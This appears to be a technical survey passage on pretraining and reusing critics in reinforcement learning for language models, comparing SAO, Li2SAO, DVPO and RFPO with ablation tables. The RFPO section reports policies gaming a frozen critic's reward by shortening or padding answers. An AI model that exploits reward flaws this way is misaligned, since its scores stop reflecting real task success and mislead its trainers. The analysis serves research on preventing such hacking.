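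Any further gain has to come from learning which tokens matter. The critic's prediction must rise when an answer reaches the right approach and fall when it contains a mistake. Shen and colleagues show two examples from a pretrained critic. On a problem about a repeating sequence, the predicted value rose when the answer listed the possible terms and again when it identified the requested one. On a multiple-choice problem, the value rose sharply after the answer computed 0.1622 and matched it to the option 0.1614. The examples are hand-picked, but they show how a finished critic should behave.

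A critic loss that drops fast and then flattens is a poor reason to stop training, because the critic may have learned only the scale of the returns.

### Large-scale pretraining in SAO

A critic matters most when there is no other way to estimate the expected reward. GRPO, the most common critic-free method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. No answer can be used for training until the slowest one in its group is finished. This delay is especially harmful in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps learning while answers are still being generated, because an answer that finished early comes from an outdated version of the policy by the time its group is complete.

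Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the wait by sampling one answer per prompt. Their method, SAO, has no group average to use as a baseline, so the quality of its updates depends on the critic. For maths, they started the policy and critic from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on solutions with calls to Python. They then warmed up the critic for 10 steps.

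Hou and colleagues also write that scaling up the data for value pretraining is essential, and they call the critic's cold start a major bottleneck. But they don't report how much data they used or the result of a run without value pretraining. Their ablations cover how the critic trains once reinforcement learning has started. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic can keep up with the policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, because the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's and most of the excess came from those layers.

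| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO with all critic weights trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| Mean of each prompt's last eight rewards, no critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The second critic update helped on both tests. Freezing attention helped a lot on AIME but barely at all on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, so its benefit is less certain. The running mean of old rewards did worst, slightly below the 80.4% that the fine-tuned model scored on AIME before reinforcement learning, so training with a single answer per prompt evidently requires a better baseline.

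SAO and GRPO were about level at first, and SAO pulled ahead after roughly 400 steps. At around the same point, explained variance also became clearly higher with two critic updates than with one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO reached 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%, both starting from 23.0%. The comparison is fair in that both used SAO's clipping rule, which drops any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it. GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps.

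The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, so the method can run at a very large scale. It's unclear from this how much of the result depends on the pretrained critic.

### What a cold critic does

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that point in *Li2SAO*. They could not obtain SAO's pretrained critic because neither the model nor the recipe for making it is public, so they built a version called LiSAO, whose critic is a copy of the policy's checkpoint with a new scalar head. They kept SAO's frozen attention, two critic updates and 10-step warm-up. At 128 answers per step, the critic trained on 1,280 answers before the policy began to learn.

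The comparison of LiSAO and GRPO used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained for 500 steps on maths problems. In one pair of runs, the models wrote out their solutions. In another, they could call a Python interpreter over up to 16 turns.

At the end of warm-up, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on written maths and −5 on tool use, so the variance of its errors was about four and six times that of the returns. Its losses were about 0.9 and 1.5, whereas always predicting 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.25 on rewards of 0 and 1. The variance of such rewards is at most 0.25, so the variance of the errors could have been as high as 1.0 and 1.5, enough to account for both losses. The main fault was therefore probably that the predictions varied without any relation to the outcome, rather than that their average was wrong.

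Bai and colleagues derive exactly how such errors reach the policy. Let $e_t$ be the critic's error at token $t$, and $V^\pi$ a critic without errors. Then

$$\hat A_t(V) - \hat A_t(V^{\pi}) = -e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j>t}\lambda^{\,j-t-1}e_j .$$

The term $-e_t$ adds only noise. The sum over later errors is the source of the bias that a $\lambda$ below 1 can introduce.

LiSAO, like SAO, sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. At the first token, the actual outcome therefore still has a weight of about $e^{-2/3}$, or 0.51, however long the answer is. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, that weight would be close to zero for a long answer. The larger weight may be why a very bad critic slowed LiSAO down but did not make it collapse.

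The delay was substantial. After 100 steps, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on written maths and 6.0 points on tool use, averaged over the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions. The gap on written maths grew to 11.1 points at step 200, then shrank to 1.7 by step 500. On tool use, LiSAO overtook GRPO and finished 1.4 points ahead. With one small model and 90 test problems, that lead could be due to chance, but the early gaps are less likely to be.

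Bai and colleagues blame the cold critic for both early gaps. The timing supports this on tool use. LiSAO was behind from the start, the critic's explained variance did not reach zero until about step 36, and the gap closed as explained variance rose from 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200. The timing fits less well on written maths, where explained variance reached zero by about step 30 but LiSAO's accuracy on the training problems fell behind only after step 50. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that a critic can add little to a group average when a written solution gets a single reward at the end.

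It also matters that zero is a low bar for explained variance. In the example with 80% and 20% prompts, GRPO could compare each answer with the average of seven others. That average is noisy, with a variance of $p(1-p)/7$ for a prompt the policy solves with probability $p$. Even so, it would explain

$$1 - \frac{0.16 + 0.16/7}{0.25} \approx 0.27$$

of the variation in rewards, with no training at all. A critic with an explained variance of 0.1 is better than a constant and still worse than the group.

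SAO had no such early deficit against GRPO. Since LiSAO copied the rest of SAO's critic recipe, this suggests that pretraining explains the difference. But the two experiments used models of different sizes and different starting checkpoints, so the comparison is not conclusive.

### Using group averages until the critic is ready

Li2SAO, the remedy that Bai and colleagues propose, trains the policy and critic together from the start instead of warming up the critic separately. At first, the policy learns from GRPO's group-relative advantages, with eight answers to each of 16 prompts. The critic learns from the same answers but doesn't influence the policy. Once the critic passes a test, the run switches permanently to one answer for each of 128 prompts and uses the critic to compute advantages.

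During the group phase, the critic's target is the return minus the group's mean reward. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25, and the targets are 0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the others. If the chance of success is $p$ for the prompt overall and $x$ at a given point in an answer, the target at that point averages $\tfrac78(x-p)$, leaving aside groups whose answers all score the same. The critic can't reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are easy, so it has to learn what separates good answers from bad ones.

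Three further rules focus the training on telling correct answers from wrong ones. The code drops groups in which every answer has the same reward. It ignores the opening tokens that an answer shares with answers that had a different outcome, since these can't show which one will succeed. An extra loss term penalises the critic unless its final prediction for a correct answer is at least 0.1 above its final prediction for a wrong one.

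The critic passes the readiness test when, for 10 steps in a row, it explains more than 20% of the variation in the centred rewards and ranks more than 65% of correct-wrong pairs in the right order. Policy training can't start before step 60, and it starts at step 150 even if the critic hasn't passed. It started at step 142 on written maths and step 137 on tool use. By this standard, a 10-step warm-up was far too short.

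The table gives average accuracy on the three AIME competitions.

| Method | Written maths, step 100 | Written maths, step 500 | Tool use, step 100 | Tool use, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

Li2SAO removed the early deficit. At step 100 it led GRPO by 7.4 points on written maths, but that lead needs another explanation, because until then its policy had used the same kind of advantages as GRPO. The two runs used different clipping rules, and their accuracy on the training problems was almost the same at that step. Whatever caused the lead at step 100 may also explain some of the lead at step 500.

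The ablations raise a similar doubt. On written maths, accuracy on AIME 2025 at step 100 was 39.0% when the critic learned centred returns and 29.4% when it learned absolute ones. Bai and colleagues say this gap emerged during the group phase, when the critic has no effect on the policy. Either the ablated run had already left that phase, or runs vary by nearly 10 points for other reasons.

Centring also means the critic has to relearn its predictions at the switch. A critic trained this way should predict zero at the start of every prompt, easy or hard, but afterwards it has to predict the actual chance of success. It seems to have relearned quickly, since Li2SAO was still 10.4 points ahead of GRPO on written maths at step 200.

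Bai and colleagues also tested the methods on SWE-bench Verified with two 30-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | LiSAO | Li2SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 21.6% | 24.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 49.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 54.2% |

The ranking is the same for both models, but with 500 test tasks, sampling error alone is about 2 points on each score. After 200 steps, LiSAO did no worse than GRPO, even with the cold critic.

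The critic did not slow training overall either. On the same eight GPUs, 500 steps of written maths took 28.9 hours with Li2SAO and 31.8 with LiSAO. GRPO took 51.5 hours with the same division of GPUs between generation and training, and 36.4 hours with a division that suited it better. Not waiting for complete groups saved more time than training the critic added.

A gradual handover can replace the single switch. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, mix the two baselines in a method called TETHER:

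$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{-i} + \rho\,V(s_{i,t}),$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other answers in the group. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the code moves it towards the value that would have predicted that batch's rewards best. On sudoku puzzles, a critic used alone from the start gave the worst policy, yet the mixture ended up giving the critic more weight there than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic was capable of becoming useful, but that its poor early predictions had held the policy back and the damage compounded.

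### Overfitting to the first policy

More warm-up is not always better, because the critic sees only the frozen policy's answers, which can differ from those it must score later. Shen and colleagues found that 5.0% of their 35-billion-parameter model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct before reinforcement learning, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps.

With rewards of −1 and +1, very long answers have an average reward of −0.90 under the initial policy and +0.24 under the later one. A critic trained only on the initial policy's answers could learn that very long answers are almost certain to fail, which is accurate for that policy. As the policy learns to use long reasoning well, the critic would undervalue it by more than half of the reward range until its own training caught up. Training the critic on more answers from the same frozen policy beforehand would reinforce the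 low estimate.

Shen and colleagues therefore pooled answers from policies of different strengths, taken from several stages of earlier experiments. They compared a critic trained on this pool with one trained only on the initial policy's answers, using each in the same reinforcement learning recipe.

| Pretraining data | Answers | Tokens | Average answer length | Final benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
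| Initial policy only | 65,536 | 0.74 billion | about 11,300 tokens | 79.86 |
| Policies of different strengths | 327,680 | 7.08 billion | about 21,600 tokens | 80.78 |

The critic trained on the pool explained more variance and had a lower loss early in reinforcement learning, and its policy improved faster. The two critics became more similar as the other one adapted to new answers, and the final difference was less than a point.

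The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the pool also had five times as many answers and nearly ten times as many tokens. A fair test would draw the same number of tokens from the initial policy. The accuracy figures still give good reason to expect the pool to do better on long answers in such a test. At a 5% success rate, an initial policy has to write 20 long answers, on average, for each correct one.

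In principle, a pooled critic may be too optimistic about the first policy, because the right prediction depends on the policy and the critic learns an average over policies. In this experiment, that drawback did not outweigh the benefits of pooling, even early on. The style of the text may give the critic some information about the policy's strength. Shen and colleagues also keep training the critic during reinforcement learning, at five times the policy's learning rate and with two passes over each batch.

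There is little direct evidence that a critic can train too long on a frozen policy, and the warm-up comparison by Yuan and colleagues is only suggestive. Venkatraman and colleagues expect pretraining the critic on diverse policies to reduce overfitting to the first policy. They cite support from reinforcement learning outside language models but did not test the idea.

### When a short warm-up is enough

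The $\lambda$ used in the policy's advantage estimates is the best guide to how much a critic without warm-up can harm the policy. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* avoided bias from the critic by keeping $\lambda$ at 1.

Venkatraman and colleagues also used $\lambda = 1$, with a critic copied from the base policy, a randomly initialized head and only 20 steps of value pretraining. They kept the pretraining short so that runs with and without a critic would use roughly the same number of answers. The critic beat the group average on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and did clearly worse on sudoku, where an answer runs over many turns and up to 32,000 tokens. Training therefore still worked after a short warm-up, but the warm-up was not always enough to make the critic worth using.

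| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | Answers per prompt | Critic training before the policy uses it | Early progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatraman and colleagues | 1 | 1 to 8 | 20 steps | Depends on the task |
| LiSAO | $1-1/(1.5L)$ | 1 | 10 steps | Well behind GRPO |
| Li2SAO | $1-1/(1.5L)$ after the switch | 8, then 1 | About 140 steps, with the policy learning too | Level with GRPO or ahead |
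| SAO | $1-1/(1.5L)$ | 1 | Large pretraining set and 10 steps | Level with GRPO |
| Shen and colleagues | $1-1/(1.5L)$ | 8 | 327,680 answers | Faster than with 65,536 answers |

A higher learning rate for the critic can also shorten the warm-up. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on tasks in a Linux terminal, such as debugging a program. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, they raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, and explained variance went from −39 to +0.11. A ratio of 30 shortened the warm-up further. For the larger model they used $1.5\times10^{-5}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy, a ratio of 15, although the paper's introduction gives 30.

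The policy's reward was the same at all of these ratios. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the critic was not the bottleneck in the terminal runs, and turned to the training data. They too set $\lambda$ to 1, which limits the harm from a bad critic, and a better baseline helps little if the policy almost never completes a task. Explained variance measures only how well the critic predicts, so it can't show whether better predictions would improve the policy.

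### Who can reuse a pretrained critic?

A long warm-up is easier to justify if several runs can reuse the resulting critic. The saved critic will be as accurate at the start of a new run as it was at the end of warm-up, provided the policy's starting checkpoint, the prompts and the reward are the same.

The terminal project changed the policy, the tasks and the reward between training the critic and reusing it. Yang and colleagues first trained a critic for one pass over 14,601 tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. The policy was learning at the same time, so this was not warm-up with a frozen policy, but they kept only the critic. They then used it to train a policy that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, this time on 15,000 different tasks. The new reward was the number of tests passed, divided by 20. They loaded the critic's weights without the optimiser's stored averages and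 ran two batches to recalibrate the critic.

From then on, explained variance never went below zero, and it settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In a run with a cold critic, it started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. But the runs also differed in their tasks, reward and starting policy, and the new reward was probably easier to predict. A task with four tests can't earn more than 0.2, so a critic can explain part of the variation just by estimating how many tests a task has.

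The quick recalibration fits the order in which critics learn. A new reward changes the scale, which the critic can correct in a few updates, while its knowledge of what progress in a terminal looks like should carry over. Hou and colleagues saw a critic adapt to a changing reward in a simulated writing task where the preferred style switched twice during training. The run with the critic recovered faster after each switch than one whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards.

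Reusing a critic is mostly an option for teams that run reinforcement learning repeatedly on related models. They have old critics and also answers from stronger policies, which Shen and colleagues included in their pool and which a team can collect only after at least one run has succeeded. Shen and colleagues have pretrained critics on as many as 1.85 million answers, for their 397-billion-parameter model. A team making its first run has neither old critics nor such answers, and it can't borrow SAO's critic while that stays private. It can still start with group averages, as Li2SAO does, which gives the critic well over a hundred steps of training on answers that the policy is learning from anyway.

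## Can one network be both reward model and critic?

A reward model and a critic have the same architecture and often start from the same checkpoint, so a project that has trained one may not need the other. Two methods use a single frozen network as both. Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) trains a value model instead of a reward model and never updates it during reinforcement learning. Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) takes a critic from a finished PPO run and uses its predictions as the reward.

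### The argument for training only a value model

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Huang, Wang and colleagues base DVPO on the observation that ordinary RLHF collects no new human judgments once the preference dataset is complete. The reward model learns from that dataset and the critic learns from the reward model's scores, so the critic can't gain more information about people's preferences than the dataset contains. They conclude that a developer might as well train a value model on the preference data directly.

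Their value model starts from the SFT checkpoint with a scalar head. It estimates $Q(\tau, s_t, a_t)$, the return to expect after the policy picks token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of the policy's answers to unrelated questions, meant to show what kind of policy will finish the answer. Training minimises

$$\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q(\tau, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(\tau, s_t, a_t)\big)^2,$$

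where $r_t$ is zero until the last token and then equals the answer's score. The answers come from UltraFeedback, where several language models answered each prompt. The scores can be the dataset's own ratings, a reward model's outputs, or simply +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other.

The value model is then frozen. The policy trains with PPO's clipped objective, but each token's advantage is just the value model's estimate for that token, with no separate reward in the update.

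The table gives results on two chat benchmarks that use a language model as judge. The first two policies are base models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

| Policy | Benchmark | Before | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
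| | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 42.6 |

DVPO has the highest score in every row and also led on a third benchmark, MT-Bench. Its lead over PPO is negligible for the 8B SFT model and about 3 to 8 points for the two Instruct models. Compared with PPO, it used 34% less GPU memory and 43% less time per step with the 3B model, and 23% and 32% less with the 8B model. These results support the abstract's claim that DVPO matches or beats standard methods on these benchmarks, but they don't settle the abstract's separate claim of equivalence.

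### What the equivalence argument leaves out

A critic learns from the reward model and from the answers the policy writes during training. The reward model adds no information beyond the preference data, but the answers show how often the current policy successfully finishes an answer it has started. The preference dataset can't contain that information because it was collected before the policy existed in its current form.

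Huang and colleagues also offer a proof. It assumes that the value derived from the reward model and the pretrained value are both within a small error of $Q^\pi$, the true value under the current policy. The two values must then be close to each other, and so must the policy updates they produce. This reasoning is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute, that a frozen network stays accurate while $\pi$ changes.

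*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic fitted to one policy's answers converges to that policy's values, even if its predictions are then used to train another policy. In asynchronous training, an older version of the policy writes the answers used to train a newer one. The two versions' values differed most near the start of an answer, when most of the text was still to come. In DVPO, the answers come from a mixture of other models, which may differ from the policy much more than two versions of one policy differ from each other.

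*$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a problem about complex numbers. Models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters write nearly the same opening and correctly find that the solutions lie on a line or a circle. The larger model then gets the answer with a short geometric argument, while the smaller one switches to trigonometry and makes mistakes. The same unfinished text therefore has a value close to 1 for the larger model and close to 0 for the smaller one.

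DVPO's input $\tau$ could in principle distinguish the two models. But the paper lists only prompts, answers and rewards as training data, and it describes the finished value model as "policy-agnostic", which it counts as an advantage. If the value model's output does not depend on which policy it is scoring, the example applies directly.

Huang and colleagues reply that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on the policy, since an answer is equally good whoever wrote it. That is true of finished answers, but a value model has to score unfinished ones, and their value depends on how the policy will continue them. The direct comparison has the same weakness, because it tests how well a model ranks other models' finished answers, which is a reward model's task. On UltraFeedback test data, the DVPO value model built on Llama 3 8B gave the better answer a higher score 68.1% of the time, compared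 with 60.6% for a critic from PPO. A critic that perfectly predicted how the current policy will do could still score badly on this test.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, measured how much knowing about the policy helps in predicting its success. They gave GPT-5 part of a solution written by the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, and asked it to estimate the chance that the policy would solve the problem. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, and it fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's actual results reached 0.051. GPT-5's much greater mathematical ability evidently didn't make up for its lack of experience with the policy.

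The $V_0$ model is the best evidence that one network could serve a changing policy. It predicts the policy's success on a new prompt from 256 of its recent results on other prompts. When two checkpoints performed differently on the same prompt, $V_0$ picked the more successful one 88% to 96% of the time, compared with 55% to 68% for a conventional critic. It could also still tell easy prompts from hard ones when Zhang and colleagues trained it on early checkpoints and tested it on later ones. But it makes its prediction before the first token, so it can't assign credit within an answer.

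### Why a stale reward is worse than a stale baseline

The effect of an outdated value depends on how the value is used. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that a baseline leaves the average policy update unchanged if it doesn't depend on the choice being judged. When $\lambda$ is 1, a critic's prediction is such a baseline, so an outdated prediction only adds noise to the update.

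Suppose the policy can continue an answer with token A, which begins a proof, or token B, which begins a guess. The models that wrote the training data succeed 20% of the time after A and 40% after B. The current policy is better at proofs, so it succeeds 80% of the time after A, but still 40% after B.

| Source of the advantage | Average after A | Average after B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward minus an outdated baseline of 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
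| Outdated value of the chosen token, as in DVPO | +0.2 | +0.4 |

When the policy is trained on actual rewards, A keeps its lead of 0.4 whatever the baseline is. The policy learns to guess if the outdated value is its only training signal.

Shan and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that value models resist reward hacking because their predictions serve only as a baseline. DVPO gives up that protection. *PVPO* (2025) keeps it by combining a fixed baseline with a return estimate that changes with the policy. A fixed prediction has no sampling noise but can be systematically wrong on unfamiliar prompts, so *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) combines it with the average of a few sampled rewards to improve the baseline.

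DVPO probably works as well as it does because its value model is a decent per-token reward model. Across four categories of RewardBench, the Llama version averages 75.5, versus 73.3 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Chat answers are also fairly short, limited to 1,024 tokens in these experiments, and competent models may finish them in similar ways. A situation like the one with the proof and the guess is more likely to arise in long reasoning.

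### Turning a finished critic into the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* presents RFPO, a method designed for long reasoning. Its critic predicts the probability of success, so the prediction at the last token can replace the verifier.

The critic came from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It started from the SFT checkpoint and trained for 800 steps on 563,200 answers that a verifier had checked. By the end, it scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same problem 84% of the time. Always ranking the shorter answer higher would have been right 58% of the time.

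The second stage starts with the policy from step 700 and the frozen critic from step 800. One pass of the critic over an answer supplies both the baseline at every token and the score at the end. With $\lambda$ at 1, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \hat r - V(s_t),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward computed from the critic's final score. Since the baseline can't bias the update, everything depends on $\hat r$.

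Using the critic's raw score as the reward was the obvious choice, but it failed badly. In an early run, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 points. The gap between the average reward and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Longer answers were wrong more often, but the critic scored them lower even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing less.

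Explained variance would not have revealed the problem, because the same network produces both the predictions and the rewards. A high value means only that the network's earlier predictions agree with its final one.

### From a continuous score to a binary one

RFPO corrects the score in two steps, using 512 answers that the verifier has checked. It first estimates how the score changes with length among correct answers and among wrong ones, averages the two trends, and subtracts the result $b(\ell)$ for an answer of length $\ell$. It then applies a threshold:

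$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_{\text{end}} - b(\ell) > 0.5215,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold makes the share of rewarded answers equal to the share of correct ones. The rule matched the verifier on 93.4% of these 512 answers.

To see whether the threshold was necessary, the paper removed it and varied the length correction. The correction's strength in the table is its spread within a group of answers, divided by the average score gap between correct and wrong answers.

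| Strength of length correction | Best AIME 2026 accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The starting policy scored 21.2%. With no correction, its answers got shorter. With the strongest correction, they grew until 97% hit the length limit and the average answer stated its result 68 times, up from about 2. The peak score of 29.2% beat the 25.0% peak of PPO with a verifier, so the continuous score seems to contain useful information that the binary one discards. But no run kept its best result, so a developer would need a reliable way to know when to stop training.

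With the threshold, an answer that has already passed gains nothing from a higher score. Average length stayed within 13% of its starting value in all three binary runs, which lasted 310 to 378 steps. The length correction was still needed, because a threshold of 0.6 without it shortened answers by 20% in 100 steps and lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

### Does RFPO match ordinary PPO?

*Unlocking the Critic* tested one checkpoint from each method after 300 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. In the half-labelled run, the verifier set the reward for a random half of the answers, and the critic set it for the rest.

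| Policy | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7% | 21.0% | 71.4% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| PPO with verifier | 25.2% | 21.7% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| RFPO, half-labelled | 22.7% | 21.2% | 72.8% | 48.5% | 41.3% |
| RFPO | 25.4% | 21.7% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

The paper concludes that RFPO performs on par with PPO. Their average scores are close, but PPO gained only 1.8 points over the starting policy, so a policy that had not improved at all would also have finished within 2 points of PPO. RFPO gained 1.1 points on average, and its score fell on AMC, another maths competition. The results show that a frozen critic can provide a stable reward for 300 steps, but they are weak evidence that it improves the policy as much as a verifier does.

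"Reward-free" also describes only the second stage. Training the critic took nearly twice as many checked answers as the 307,200 that a 300-step run generates. RFPO saves 107 GPU-hours per 300-step run, but the run that produced the critic took 939, so those hours are easiest to justify when that run was needed anyway.

A more distinctive benefit is that the critic can score unfinished answers. When a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off about half the answers, RFPO averaged 47.6% on validation problems and PPO 46.6%. But with a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no answers were finished, and validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1% even as the training success rate rose.

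### How long does a frozen estimate last?

In the binary runs that the paper checked, the RFPO critic's accuracy at separating correct answers from wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. Its threshold for rewarding answers became less reliable, however, because the policy produced more wrong answers that passed it. The share of rewarded answers was at most 1 percentage point above the share of correct ones at the start, and about 5 points above by step 300.

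This was also an easy test, because the policy's success rate on training problems rose only from about 52% to 54%. The policy that Shen and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps changed far more.

RFPO has an advantage over DVPO because it takes its reward from the end of the answer, where the right score doesn't change with the policy. DVPO takes its reward from every token, including early ones, whose values depend most on the policy. Early predictions are also a weak guide to whether a particular attempt will succeed. After 1,024 tokens, RFPO's critic ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one at the same problem only 60% of the time, compared with 84% after 4,096.

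Even scores for finished answers can go out of date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed reward model can become a poor fit as the policy's answers move away from its training data, even with unlimited training data. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a related result for a critic that writes advice instead of predicting rewards. Freezing that critic lowered the agents' final performance, and in a simulated web shop the damage appeared only later in training, after a strong start.

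Huang and colleagues say that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggest refreshing the value model from time to time with new preference data. For RFPO, occasional labels may be enough. In the half-labelled run, among the answers the critic scored, the share rewarded exceeded the share correct by 2.6 points, about half the gap without labels. RFPO never refits its threshold, but the ranking held and only the cut-off drifted, so checking another few hundred answers every hundred steps would probably correct most of the error.

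## Which checkpoint should the reference model be?

The reference model stays frozen at the policy's starting point so that the KL penalty can measure how far the policy has moved. A frozen value model, by contrast, goes out of date as the policy changes.

Developers normally use an exact copy of the policy's starting checkpoint as the reference model. At the first step, the policy and the reference model give every token the same probability, so every log ratio is zero. The average penalty is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first updates follow the reward alone. From then on, the penalty measures only what reinforcement learning has changed.

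If the reference were any checkpoint other than the policy's starting one, the penalty would pull the policy toward it from the start of training. Suppose the policy starts from an SFT checkpoint, the reference is the base checkpoint, and the log ratio averages 0.1 per token. Over a 300-token answer the log ratios sum to 30, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is 1.5 points. The policy could then earn reward by undoing its fine-tuning. The reference also needs the policy's tokenizer, because the code compares the two models token by token. If the policy trains only small adapters, switching them off gives back the starting checkpoint, which meets both conditions.

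### How the reference's preferences survive training

With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best possible policy is the one that Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama with Gemma:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$,

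$$\beta\log Z - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So no policy can score above $\beta\log Z$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reference gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are $0.8$ and $0.2e \approx 0.54$, so the best policy still gives the worse answer more often, with probabilities of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. If the reference gives each answer 0.5, the best policy gives A 0.27 and B 0.73. The table shows B's probability for other values of $\beta$.

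| $\beta$ | Reference gives B 0.2 | Reference gives B 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The reward multiplies the odds of B by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever the odds were before. A larger $\beta$ makes the multiplier smaller, so the odds stay closer to the reference model's.

The reference still matters when $\beta$ is 0.05, as in the summarisation runs. The multiplier for one point of reward is then about 485 million, but the reference's probabilities for whole answers can differ by factors that large. If its log probabilities for two answers are 20 apart, the difference cancels exactly one point of reward. An average difference of half a unit per token over 40 tokens is enough to produce that gap.

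### Does the reference bias the result?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty biases the policy even when the reward model is perfect. They want the policy to give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the policy should suggest coffee 70% of the time. Let $h$ be the share of people who prefer coffee, and $q$ the probability that the reference suggests coffee when tea is the only alternative. With $\beta$ at 1, the KL solution instead suggests coffee with probability

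$$p = \frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)(1-h)}.$$

If the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time, the 70% becomes 95%. If it suggests coffee only 20% of the time, the 70% becomes 37%, so the policy suggests the less popular drink more often. If the reference gives an answer almost no probability, the preferences of people who favor that answer have almost no effect on the policy. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

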